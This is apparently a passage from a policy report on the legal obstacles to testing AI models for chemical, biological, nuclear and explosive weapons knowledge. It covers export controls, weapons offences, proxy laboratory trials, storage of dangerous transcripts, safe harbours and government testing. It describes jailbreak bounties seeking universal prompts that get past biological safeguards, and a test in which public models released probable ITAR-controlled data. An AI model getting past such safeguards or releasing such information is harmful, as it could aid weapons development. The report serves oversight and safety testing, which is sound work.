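ITAR material could still matter a great deal. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold and Anthropic's CB-2 both concern new biological threats, which are more likely to involve agents modified to cause harm. The controls may therefore have little effect on tests of whether a model can help a novice with a known pathogen, but more effect on tests of whether it can help an expert create something worse. Specialists for the second kind of test are scarcer, and the potential damage is greater.

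Multi-year authorisations also weaken the claim about timing, because only the first application should delay a test. A large developer knows it will release several models a year and can apply well in advance. A small evaluator that wins a contract at short notice, or a company that suddenly needs a plant disease specialist, has less time to plan.

The article's weakest claim is about what companies actually do, because it doesn't identify a test that a company delayed, shortened or restricted to Americans because of export controls. It cites OpenAI's complaint to the White House as evidence of real operational problems, but OpenAI gave no example either. Hopkins, Mehta and Cicero (2025) answered the same White House request on behalf of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security in *Response to AI Regulatory Reform RFI*. They supported outside biosecurity testing and described several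 obstacles to it, including cost and the government's limited capacity, but didn't mention export controls.

The problem may still be real, because a company that had left a specialist out of a test, or shown him something without a licence, would have little reason to announce it. The argument is therefore a sound warning, but it is unproven that companies are doing these things. Companies could settle much of the question by publishing how many licences they requested for testing, how long each took and how often they went ahead without the specialist.

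### Liability for what a model tells the public

Bloomfield and colleagues point out that export controls can also encourage testing. If a public model gives controlled biological information to foreign users, the company that developed or runs it may be responsible for the export. That possibility gives the company a reason to test what its model can reveal.

Just Security similarly concludes that when a model runs on its developer's own servers, the developer best fits the EAR's definition of an exporter, which is the person in the United States with authority to determine and control the sending of an item. The developer decides who has access and which filters to use. Civil liability for export violations is strict, meaning it doesn't depend on fault, so a company would not escape it just because a user had tricked the model.

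This incentive is less reliable than it sounds. Criminal penalties generally require a wilful violation, and a report showing that the company knew about the problem could help a prosecutor. A cautious lawyer might therefore recommend testing only if the company is prepared to act on the results. No agency seems to have penalised a developer for a chatbot's answer to a member of the public, so the threat of penalties is largely theoretical for now.

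Khawam and Schnabel both work for the Law Reform Institute, which studies AI policy and national security law. Its researchers tested publicly available models from four leading American developers on several categories of military equipment covered by the ITAR. They worked with an expert who used to help the State Department decide which items the ITAR control. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled technical data in at least one category.

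The researchers asked only straightforward questions and didn't try to get round the models' safeguards, so a determined user could probably have obtained more. But the institute presented the test as a proof of concept, and "at least one category" could mean that most answers were harmless. Nobody built the equipment to check whether the information was correct. The State Department didn't rule on the answers, so the finding depends on expert judgement of how it would have ruled.

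The institute has not said which categories it tested, because it doesn't want to show people where to look. This is a reasonable precaution, but it means outsiders can't repeat the test or tell whether it included biological agents. The results also don't measure uplift.

### Technology control plans

A company can reduce the risk of an accidental deemed export with a technology control plan, which is a set of written rules on who may see controlled information and how the company keeps it from everyone else. Universities, national laboratories and defence contractors already use such plans. Just Security recommends that AI companies adopt them, with personnel screening, training, regular audits, restrictions on digital and physical access, and logs of how staff use internal models.

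AI companies have a particular need for this because the versions they test may lack the public version's safeguards and may be more capable. Foreign nationals also make up a large part of the technical staff at American AI companies, and any of them could come across controlled information while checking something unrelated.

Under a plan for the three specialists in the example, the team would sort the results into folders before inviting anyone to read them. The Canadian and the Briton would have access to the first two folders, and the South African only to the first. US persons would run the live sessions on sensitive subjects. If an answer strayed into a more restricted subject, they would stop, move the transcript and ask for legal advice.

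Sorting is the difficult part because a language model can produce a new document every few seconds, whereas a conventional defence contractor knows which drawings are on its server. Software could flag likely problems, but a person with legal and technical knowledge would still have to decide the close cases. A plan also doesn't replace a licence, so good record-keeping won't entitle the South African to read the second folder, even if he is the only person who can judge it.

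### What companies and lawyers have asked for

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer proposed to the White House science office that Commerce and State issue general authorisations for exports and deemed exports connected with AI safety work in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear "and other sensitive domains" (Lehane, 2025). Alternatively, the agencies could confirm that such work doesn't need authorisation. Either way, companies could test with vetted staff without a long application process.

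The wording doesn't specify who would vet the staff, whether nationals of every country could take part or what records a company would have to keep. A general authorisation could include conditions on all these points. Confirming that no authorisation was necessary would give the government much less control over how companies used their new freedom.

Bloomfield and colleagues make a more detailed proposal in two parts. Commerce and State would first issue guidance explaining which licences, including multi-year ones, suit AI testing, and confirming that good-faith testing doesn't violate the ban on supporting weapons work. They would also promise to answer licence applications within a fixed time. This part could happen quickly because it mostly explains existing powers.

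The agencies would then create a licence exception under the EAR and a matching exemption under the ITAR, so that approved organisations could work with foreign specialists without applying for a licence each time. Possible conditions include limiting the exemption to people from low-risk countries, screening staff, keeping records for government inspection and carrying out periodic audits. Under the proposal, the agencies would also address chemical, radiological and nuclear testing.

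A nationality limit would make the exemption easier to defend but less useful. The Canadian and the Briton would gain access to the third folder, which may be the proposal's greatest benefit, but the South African might gain nothing. A complete nuclear exemption would also require the Energy Department to act, because neither Commerce nor State could remove the Part 810 requirements by itself.

### What the government has done

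As of early December 2026, neither Commerce nor State appears to have granted the exemptions or published the guidance. Both changed or proposed to change related rules during the autumn.

On 1 October, the State Department proposed a package of ITAR amendments. According to Legal 500's *DDTC Publishes ITAR Omnibus Amendments Proposed Rule* (2026), the package would add an exemption for sending certain foreign-made military items back to the manufacturer or an authorised service provider for work such as inspection and repair. It would also clarify that the ITAR doesn't cover some unclassified descriptions of what an item does, as long as they don't explain how. That could make it slightly easier to discuss a test in general terms, but not to share the technical answers that specialists need to grade.

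The State Department also asked for comments on technical data that has civilian uses or is widely available abroad, as Mondaq's *Department Of State Proposes Targeted ITAR And USML Decontrols* (2026) reports. AI companies could have responded by arguing for a testing exemption before comments closed on 30 November.

Commerce's main new rule took effect on 19 November and concerns advanced chips, including their remote use by Chinese companies. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the new rule also formally cancels the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, including its controls on the weights of advanced models. The cancellation removes one possible restriction on sharing a model with foreign testers, although the government had already said it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. The new rule doesn't address the release of biological or chemical information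 during a test.

Earlier in the year, Commerce had briefly imposed much stricter controls on Anthropic. On 12 June, it sent the company a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could access its Mythos and Fable models. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* says this included Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic couldn't separate users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.

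The government's concern was reportedly cybersecurity, but the letter also affected testing models for weapons risks. The usual rules let a foreign specialist use a model as long as it doesn't release controlled information, whereas the letter would have required a licence to ask it anything. A second letter, on 26 June, exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and certain trusted partners for Mythos 5. The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that access to Fable returned on 1 July with additional safeguards, and that nothing about the episode appeared in the Federal Register.

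Commerce's legal authority for the letter is doubtful. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS said that remote use of cloud software is not an export unless it involves a transfer of technology or source code. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has sued to overturn the directive. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, worries that individual decisions like this one could become policy without public consultation. A company that depends on foreign specialists for testing needs a way to identify them and manage their access separately, because a complete shutdown stops the testing too.

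As those old advisory opinions suggest, companies can ask BIS how it interprets the existing rules without waiting for a new exemption. A published opinion on a realistic testing arrangement would offer less security than a regulation, but every developer could use it to judge whether the weapons ban puts an American tester at legal risk.

### British and European rules

European and US control lists both identify military and dual-use items by their technical specifications, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Regulating Transfers of AI Algorithms, Training Data and Models*. The lists also overlap heavily in biology because the Australia Group coordinates them.

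Neither the European Union nor the United Kingdom has a general deemed export rule. The EU's Dual-Use Regulation of 2021 mostly controls technology that leaves the EU, including by email or through a shared server. A company in Berlin can usually show listed biological technology to a South African specialist in its office, but may need a licence if he opens the file in Johannesburg. The EU does restrict technical assistance for weapons of mass destruction, even to a visitor who lives outside the EU, but the restriction depends on the intended use.

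British law similarly controls technology sent abroad and restricts transfers within the country when the supplier knows that the technology is for weapons of mass destruction elsewhere. The government also uses the Academic Technology Approval Scheme to screen many foreign researchers in sensitive subjects before they begin work. Americans, Canadians and EU citizens are exempt, but South Africans generally are not. Britain therefore relies more than the United States does on checking researchers before they start, and less on checking what they see afterwards.

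American export rules still apply to an American company that moves the review to London. Sending controlled results there is an export, and the rules can also apply when the British team shares them. A British developer testing its own model with its own material has more freedom to include the South African specialist.

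## Weapons offences, dangerous materials and harmless substitutes

Export controls restrict who may see a test's results. Some testers also worry that running a test could be a weapons crime, with a possible life sentence, though American law gives them little reason to fear this if they only question a model and mean no harm. The legal risk is greater in a laboratory, where even a well-meaning scientist can commit a crime by possessing the wrong material. Researchers therefore usually study a harmless substitute, which makes their results harder to apply to real weapons.

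### Four American offences

Title 18 of the U.S. Code contains most of the main federal crimes. Four of its sections matter most here.

| Section | Prohibited act | State of mind | Room for peaceful work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 175 (biological) | Developing, making, acquiring or possessing an agent, toxin or delivery system for use as a weapon, or helping a foreign state or organisation to do so | Knowledge | Protective work, genuine research and other peaceful purposes don't count as use as a weapon |
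| 229 (chemical) | Developing, making, acquiring, possessing or using a chemical weapon, or helping someone else to | Knowledge | The definition of a chemical weapon leaves out chemicals for permitted purposes |
| 831 (nuclear material) | Handling nuclear material without lawful authority in a way that causes or risks serious harm; also theft, smuggling and threats | Intent or knowledge, depending on the act | Lawful authority |
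| 842(p) (information) | Teaching someone to make or use an explosive or a weapon of mass destruction, or distributing information about it | Intent that someone use the information for a federal crime of violence, or knowledge that the recipient plans to | None stated, but peaceful teaching lacks the required intent or knowledge |

Section 175 mainly covers physical things, so a tester who saves a chatbot's explanation of how to grow a pathogen doesn't possess a biological agent. The ban on helping a foreign state or organisation is wider, but an ordinary tester is helping a developer find out what its model can do. When Congress passed the original act in 1990, it said it did not intend to restrict peaceful research.

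The ban in the U.S. Code's *Chemical Weapons* chapter covers people who knowingly assist "in any way", but only if they are helping someone break it. In an ordinary test, nobody is trying to do so. The chapter's few exemptions mostly concern officials who hold a weapon until they can destroy it. Researchers are protected instead by the U.S. Code's definition of a chemical weapon, which excludes a toxic chemical if its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and has a suitable type and quantity. A parallel definition in the U.S. Code lists peaceful research among those purposes.

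The Supreme Court has also read the chemical weapons ban narrowly. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), it held that Congress had not meant the ban to cover a woman who spread irritant chemicals on a romantic rival's door, car and mailbox. Having excluded a real chemical assault, the Court is unlikely to apply the ban to a safety test.

Section 831, in the U.S. Code's *Explosives and Other Dangerous Articles* (2022) chapter, is the easiest to rule out because it concerns plutonium, enriched uranium and radioactive by-products, and a conversation with a model involves none of them. A model's answer to a nuclear question could still break the secrecy rules or export controls.

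Section 842(p) of the U.S. Code matters most because it applies to information. It covers weapons of mass destruction as well as explosives. The Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* notes that courts have treated email as distribution in other contexts, so sending a transcript to a grader could count as distributing the information in it.

To commit the offence, the sender would still have to intend a crime or know of someone else who does. A tester who tells the model that he is planning an attack is playing a part, and the company knows it, so neither has that intent or knowledge. Actual prosecutions involve very different facts. In 2020, a soldier from Fort Riley in Kansas pleaded guilty under this section after giving bomb-making instructions to an undercover agent who had talked about attacking a politician.

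If a company learned that one of its testers wanted to build a weapon, an employee who then sent him more answers might have the knowledge that section 842(p) requires. The section does not cover carelessness, such as accidentally posting a dangerous transcript online, so it does little to make companies store their test material safely.

### The fear of an investigation

No prosecutor appears to have charged anyone under these sections for testing an AI model in good faith. But an investigation can do great damage even without a weapons charge. In 2004, the FBI investigated the American artist Steve Kurtz for bioterrorism after police found laboratory equipment and bacteria in his home. He used them in exhibitions. A grand jury indicted him for mail and wire fraud over how he had obtained harmless bacteria, but not for a weapons offence. A judge dismissed the case four years later.

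Unlike Kurtz, a tester at a keyboard has no physical samples. Still, the words "imprisoned for life" in section 175 may well deter a doctoral student from choosing this field.

Some evidence suggests that legal uncertainty affects AI research in general. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, describe researchers who wait for others to go first, choose milder problems or share their findings only with close contacts. These accounts come from informal discussions with colleagues and mostly concern how companies might react, so they are weaker evidence about the effect of weapons law.

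The Justice Department could remove much of the uncertainty by publishing a policy. In 2022, it announced that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith computer security research. A similar statement about weapons testing would not bind the courts, but testers would know how prosecutors understand the law. Until then, a tester can protect herself by getting written authorisation that specifies the purpose of the test, the models it covers and the people who may see the results. The document can't make a crime lawful, but it is good evidence of what she intended.

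### British law on holding information

The risk is somewhat greater in Britain, because a person can commit an offence there just by holding information. Section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 applies to anyone who collects, records or possesses information likely to be useful to a person committing or preparing an act of terrorism. Since 2019 it has also covered viewing such information online and has carried a maximum sentence of 15 years.

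The prosecution must show that the defendant knew what kind of information they had, but does not have to prove a terrorist purpose. A tester in London who saves a chatbot's instructions for a bomb could therefore meet the basic definition. She would have to rely on the defence of reasonable excuse. Once she produces enough evidence to raise it, the prosecution must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

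The act lists academic research and journalism as examples of a reasonable excuse. It doesn't mention safety testing for a company, but the list is not exhaustive. A tester with a contract and proper records should have a strong case. The Director of Public Prosecutions must approve any prosecution in England and Wales.

A legal defence offers less protection against arrest than against conviction. In 2008, police arrested Rizwaan Sabir, a postgraduate student at the University of Nottingham, because he had downloaded an al-Qaeda training manual for his research. They held him for about a week and released him without charge, and the force later paid him £20,000. British testers have more reason than American testers to arrange authorisation in advance.

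Britain's other main weapons offences resemble the American ones. The Biological Weapons Act 1974 and the Chemical Weapons Act 1996 cover agents, chemicals and equipment, and both allow for peaceful purposes.

### When the test moves into a laboratory

A written answer can't show whether a person could carry out the work, so the most convincing test would be to have someone try. Doing this with a real weapons agent would be dangerous and usually illegal.

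The United States keeps a list of "select agents", pathogens and toxins that it considers a severe threat to health or agriculture. Anyone who knowingly possesses one without the required registration faces up to five years in prison, however good the purpose. A laboratory must satisfy government inspectors to register, and the FBI checks each person who will have access. The law excludes some people altogether, including anyone under indictment for a serious crime. Only people working under the authority of the Secretary of Health and Human Services may handle smallpox virus, and anyone else who does so faces at least 25 years in prison.

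The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts the chemicals it covers into three schedules. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents and other chemicals with little use outside weapons, which the treaty permits only in small quantities for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. Schedule 3 contains chemicals with large industrial uses, and the main duties are to report production and accept inspections. Radioactive sources usually need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission or a state.

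Most dealings in explosives require a federal licence or permit, and the explosives must be kept in approved storage. Anyone who discovers a theft or loss from their stock must report it within 24 hours. Most foreigners on temporary visas may not possess explosives. The British and Canadian specialists from the export example could therefore read a model's answer about a device, but in most cases they could not help test the device.

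An AI company could hire a laboratory that already has the right registration. The laboratory would still have to justify giving dangerous material to novices, and no responsible biosafety committee would approve it.

### A trial with harmless tasks

Researchers therefore use proxy tasks. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe the largest public trial of this type in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet and 76 to use only the internet. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and had their safety filters switched off.

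The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Participants could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions. Everyone had safety training and a four-hour course on using language models, but nobody taught them the laboratory work. They received goals without instructions and had to choose materials from a stock list that included irrelevant items.

The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus and measuring RNA. The middle three represent the core of reverse genetics, making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a type that doesn't cause disease, the bacteria were a harmless laboratory strain, and the RNA was unrelated to either. The researchers also kept the tasks separate, so that no participant went from a sequence to a virus in one continuous process.

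Four people with language models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. That difference is too small to show whether the models helped or hindered. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so access to the models might have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it.

The trial was too small to settle the question because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without a model and 40.4% with one. At the rate they saw in the internet group, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

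The other results favour the models slightly. In the cell-growing task, the group with models succeeded more often (68.8% against 55.3%) and finished about six days sooner on average. That group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. In an unplanned analysis, the researchers pooled all five tasks and estimated that a model multiplies success on a typical task by 1.42, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models probably helped a little with individual steps, but it is unclear whether they helped people finish.

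The participants' experience helps explain why the effect was modest. The models often suggested wrong sequences and materials for the DNA task, and novices had trouble noticing these errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like. Of the participants who had access to models, 40% never uploaded a photograph for the model to examine.

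### What harmless tasks cost in evidence

The trial left out some of the hardest parts of making a weapon. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the steps together, and they received ready-made DNA fragments.

This makes failure more informative than success. Someone who can't finish the simplified tasks in eight weeks in a well-equipped laboratory would probably fail at the real ones too, but someone who finishes them might still fail later. The low success rates are therefore mildly reassuring about novices with the models of 2025. The comparison between the groups is harder to apply to a real attack, because a model might help most with the parts the trial left out, such as planning the whole project or finding a substitute for a missing ingredient.

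Proxy tasks also reveal little about safeguards. A model has less reason to refuse a request for help with a harmless virus, so researchers have to test separately whether it would refuse the same request for a dangerous one.

Another drawback is the time required. Participants attended 37 sessions on average, for a combined total of about 22,600 hours. That is over 40 times the maximum possible for Anthropic's two Mythos 5.2 scenarios. The results appeared in February 2026, six months after the last session, and the companies have released several stronger models since. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst case for the newest models.

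Large trials also need specialists. Jens Kuhn sat on the advisory board for this trial, and Moritz Hanke was on a committee that decided which participants had attended enough to be included in a secondary analysis. Both also spoke to The New York Times about the newspaper's chatbot transcripts. The Frontier Model Forum helped fund the trial but had no authority over its design.

Specialists registered to work with dangerous agents could make proxy tasks more informative without repeating the dangerous work. They could identify which skills carry over from the harmless virus and which steps missing from the proxy tasks beginners usually get wrong. Their advice would be most useful before a trial begins, since nobody can add a missing task afterwards.

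### Storing dangerous answers

Testing a model on harmless substitute tasks leaves fewer dangerous records than questioning it directly about weapons. A company that has done the latter may hold thousands of transcripts, some of which could help an attacker. It should keep them out of its ordinary chat logs and training data, encrypt them and give access only to named people who need them. It should also record whenever someone opens or copies a transcript, so that it can trace a leak.

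Graders' corrections should be stored separately from the transcripts, with a different access list, so that a thief would need to take both to learn what the answers say and which ones work.

Deleting files is the surest way to prevent their theft. But a company that deletes everything can't show a regulator why it judged a model safe, ask a second specialist to check the grading, or compare the model's answers with those of its next model.

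The law sometimes forbids a company to delete the material. American companies must preserve relevant records once they can reasonably expect a lawsuit, and destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime. In May 2025, a judge in the copyright case brought by The New York Times and others ordered OpenAI to keep chat logs it would normally have deleted. The order applied until that September and concerned users' conversations, but a court could make a similar order about test transcripts.

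Other record-keeping duties apply even without a lawsuit. Export rules generally require companies to keep records of controlled transfers for five years. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers that sign it to keep documentation of their safety evaluations for ten years. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went furthest. It would have required developers to keep enough detail for someone else to repeat their tests, for as long as the model was in use and five years after that. Lawmakers rewrote much of the act before finalising it.

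A company can meet most of these duties without keeping every dangerous sentence where its staff can easily read it. It could keep a working record with the date, model version, subject, score and reason for the decision, and lock the full text in an offline store that two people must open together. The working record could include a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the full text, so that an auditor could confirm that nobody had altered the original. The company would delete the full text on a set date unless its lawyers had told it to wait.

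### Testers outside the companies

Independent researchers who break no weapons law can still breach AI companies' terms of service, which forbid users to seek dangerous content. A company can close a researcher's account, which may end her other work with its models. It could also sue her for unauthorised access or for getting round technical protections. GAO's investigators tested four chatbots without telling the companies, but few researchers have the standing of a federal agency.

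Longpre and colleagues knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts used for public-interest research. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers. The one case they describe concerned copyright, so it is unclear how often companies have suspended people for asking about weapons.

The proposal is for companies to make two promises. A legal safe harbour would be a promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow published rules, such as reporting flaws promptly. A technical safe harbour would be a promise not to penalise those researchers' accounts. Universities or other trusted bodies could approve researchers in advance, or companies could offer an independent appeal after a suspension. Under the proposal, the company alone would not decide who acted in good faith, since it may dislike the findings.

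These promises would work less well for weapons than for most other subjects. A company can give up its right to sue, but it can't grant immunity from criminal law or export controls. The suggested rules also let researchers publish a flaw after an agreed period, usually 90 days, unless publication would be illegal. This is sensible for a software bug, which the company can fix in the meantime, but a workable plan for a biological attack would still be dangerous after 90 days, even if publishing it were lawful. A safe harbour for weapons testing would need a separate rule that let researchers publish the fact that a flaw exists while keeping the model's answer confidential.

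Longpre and a larger group extended this idea in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). They proposed standard forms for reporting flaws, company programmes that accept reports about many kinds of harm, and a way to pass a report to every developer it affects. Sharing reports this way would be useful for weapons risks, because a method that defeats one company's safeguards sometimes works on another's. It would also give more people access to the method, so the recipients would need rules on storage.

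Companies have since made narrower offers. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the 2024 proposal, although Longpre and colleagues found the scope ambiguous. For biology, it has mainly offered prizes. In July 2025, it promised $25,000 to the first person to find a universal jailbreak, a single prompt that would get past the safeguards on all ten of its biological and chemical questions (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered the same amount for five questions on biology. Later that year, OpenAI (2026) doubled the reward to $50,000 and extended the programme to GPT-5.6. Anthropic ran a similar programme in 2025.

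These bounties give selected testers permission to do what the terms of service normally forbid. Under the terms of July 2025 and April 2026, OpenAI vetted applicants and put every prompt, answer and finding under a confidentiality agreement, so accepted researchers can't publish critical results. Researchers whom OpenAI turns down get no protection. The bounties also test safeguards and don't measure uplift, which is how much a model adds to someone's ability to cause harm.

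It is reasonable to keep the prompts secret, but OpenAI could still publish how many people took part, how many succeeded and how long each repair took.

### Would the rules for child-safety testing transfer?

Testers face a much clearer legal problem when they check whether a model will produce images of child sexual abuse. American law makes it a crime to knowingly possess such images and has no general exception for testing AI. If the model produces one, the tester may possess illegal material as soon as it appears on the screen.

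OpenAI therefore asked for different kinds of help with child-safety testing and weapons testing. In his October 2025 letter to the White House, Lehane proposed that the Justice Department give responsible companies immunity for child-safety testing. They would have to work under strict containment and follow procedures approved by the department's specialists or a body such as the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. For weapons testing, he asked only for relief from export licensing. This suggests that OpenAI saw licensing as a bigger obstacle to weapons tests than the risk of prosecution, though a lobbying letter is not a full legal analysis. The Justice Department does not appear to have announced any such immunity.

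In November 2025, the British government proposed an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations to test models for these images. It also promised to bring together experts to work out how to store the material securely and protect the testers' wellbeing.

Extending the American immunity proposal to weapons testing would achieve little. Immunity helps child-safety testers because the images they may generate are themselves illegal, while a chatbot's description of a weapon usually is not. An immunity limited to the four weapons offences would mostly protect testers from charges that should fail anyway. It would not change the export rules or the secrecy of nuclear data, and it should not cover the unregistered possession of a pathogen.

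The British approach would transfer better because section 58 makes it risky to hold information. An authorised tester would know before starting that she was acting lawfully, instead of explaining herself after an arrest. The authorisation could also set conditions on storage, access and deletion, which section 842(p) in the United States does not do.

Someone would have to approve the testers and their procedures, which is harder for weapons than for illegal images of children. Child-protection organisations already handle such images under agreements with the police, and their analysts can usually recognise them. No single body has this role for chemical, biological, nuclear and explosive information, and approving a test of nuclear knowledge might require a security clearance.

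## Testing by government bodies and who sees the results

Nobody has the job of approving private tests of weapons knowledge, but several governments test AI models themselves. The United States and Britain rely on voluntary agreements with developers. The European Union can demand access to a model and fine a company that refuses. In all three places, the public learns little of what the tests show about weapons.

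### What a government tester can add

Intelligence agencies may know who is trying to build a weapon and what is stopping them, while a company's threat model is partly guesswork. If an agency knew that a particular group included trained chemists but kept failing at one step, testers could check whether a model helps with that step.

Companies have some information of their own about threats. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* mentions a September report in which Anthropic said it had shut down several possible attempts by scientists to use Claude for research that could have led to biological weapons. Officials don't normally see such conversations unless the company shares them, so companies and governments each have evidence the other could use.

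Governments also employ specialists with security clearances and have computers approved for secret work. Both matter most for nuclear and chemical weapons. Even in biology, a government is likely to know more than a company about foreign weapons programmes.

A government can give its testers legal authority that a company lacks, such as permission to read classified files or to work in a laboratory registered for dangerous pathogens. That authority doesn't always include power over the developer. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre, can't require a company to submit a model, delay a release or add a safeguard.

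Its findings may not influence other officials much either. The centre seems to have tested Anthropic's technology only days before the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to Mythos and Fable in June 2026. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the tests had little effect on the decision, which came out of a struggle among senior officials and business leaders.

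### How a model reaches a classified computer

Many government tests involve no secrets. If the questions come from open literature, staff can send them to a model on the company's own servers, much as a customer would.

Testing a model on the developer's own systems doesn't work for questions based on government intelligence, because the developer could read them in its logs. A question about an obscure production method might reveal that the government knows a foreign programme uses it, even if the model's answer is useless. The developer therefore has to supply a copy of the model, usually with fewer safeguards, to run on a government-approved system.

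Cleared specialists question the model on the system and the details stay there, as in Anthropic's nuclear partnership with the NNSA. Before anything goes back to the company, someone has to decide what its staff may see, such as an overall score, a level of concern or general advice on safeguards.

The feedback most useful to developers is often the hardest for governments to release. If officials told a developer that its model was unusually good at one stage of making a nerve agent, its engineers would know what to filter, but they would also know which stage the government considers important.

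Developers also have secrets to protect. A stolen copy of a model could be very valuable to a competitor, and a copy without safeguards could be dangerous, so developers want agreements that limit who in government can use the model, for what purpose and for how long.

### The American agreements

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. In August 2024, it announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to test models and do research. That November, it and its British counterpart published a joint report on a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The report included results on biology questions.

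In October 2024, a national security memorandum from the Biden administration made the institute the government's main contact for voluntary testing of privately developed models. It also told the Energy Department to develop tests for nuclear and radiological risks, and asked several agencies to plan classified tests for chemical and biological risks.

In November, the institute set up a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security, or TRAINS. The original members included the Defense and Energy departments, ten of Energy's national laboratories, Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. They agreed to develop tests together and run joint red-teaming exercises on subjects including nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological security.

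The taskforce has survived the change of administration. NIST said in an update to *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* that TRAINS had participants from more than ten agencies as of May 2026. The memorandum's status is less clear. According to *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026), President Trump told officials in January 2025 to undo his predecessor's measures regulating advanced AI. Trump's own memorandum of June 2026 is mainly about how the national security agencies buy and use AI.

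The institute has also changed its name twice. In June 2025, it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Department of Commerce said the centre would coordinate with the Defense and Energy departments and the intelligence agencies on testing. It had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) by late October 2026, when it released a chemistry test with the company Scale AI.

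In May 2026, the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* adds that the centre had renegotiated its two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that the new agreements allow testing in classified environments and that developers supply versions of their models with reduced safeguards. The centre had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some of unreleased models.

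That figure is hard to interpret because nobody has said how many of the 40 evaluations covered weapons. An evaluation could be a quick set of computer-scored questions or several weeks of testing with a group of specialists. Later in May, the Commerce Department removed the description of the new agreements from its website without explanation, according to Transformer.

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* says the centre's current job is to lead "unclassified evaluations", focused on risks such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Nuclear weapons are not on the list, most likely because CAISSI handles relations with companies while the Energy Department and other agencies do the secret work.

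CAISI has little money for its many tasks. Transformer puts CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million, with $10 million from Congress and the rest from half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. That has to pay for testing for weapons risks, assessing foreign models and helping to write standards.

### An executive order about hacking

The government's newest arrangement for testing models before release has little to do with CBRNE weapons. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave agencies 60 days to set up two things.

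One was a classified process for assessing "the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic intelligence service, consults other officials and decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The other was a voluntary framework under which developers can ask whether a model qualifies and give the government access to it.

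Under the order, developers can provide access for up to 30 days before they release a covered model to "other trusted partners", organisations that get it early to improve the security of critical infrastructure. News reports often describe this as up to 30 days of access before release, but the public may get the model later than those partners do. Because 30 days is a maximum, a company could offer a single day. The order also rules out using this section to create a compulsory licence.

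The order does not mention chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. It names the Treasury, the NSA, Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency and NIST, but not the Energy Department or the health agencies, which could take part only as "other agencies".

A model that could design dangerous proteins but was poor at hacking would therefore fall outside the order. This may not matter much for the largest general models, which tend to be good at both, but it matters more for specialised biological models, which may never come near the cyber threshold.

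Once the government has access to a covered model, officials might also be able to test it for weapons risks. The order doesn't forbid this, but it allows for agreements that restrict how the government uses the model. Thirty days would be enough for question sets and a round of expert red-teaming, but not for anything like the eight-week laboratory trial with novices. Officials can also take more than thirty days to settle a new question about nuclear classification.

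CBRN testing in the United States therefore still depends mostly on CAISSI's voluntary agreements, the TRAINS taskforce and whatever arrangements the Energy Department has with individual companies. Explosives seem to have no comparable programme, only GAO's one-off test in the spring.

The NSA's role has drawn criticism that would apply equally to testing models for weapons risks. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the agency's director both sets the standard and judges models against it, so no outsider can catch a mistake. She suggests that federally funded research centres with secure facilities could act as outside assessors. The obvious candidates for nuclear questions would be the weapons laboratories, but the NNSA oversees them, so they would be more credible when checking its calculations than when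 reviewing its priorities.

The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that developers may not know in advance whether a model meets the secret threshold. It also expects the voluntary system to become hard to refuse if most large companies join.

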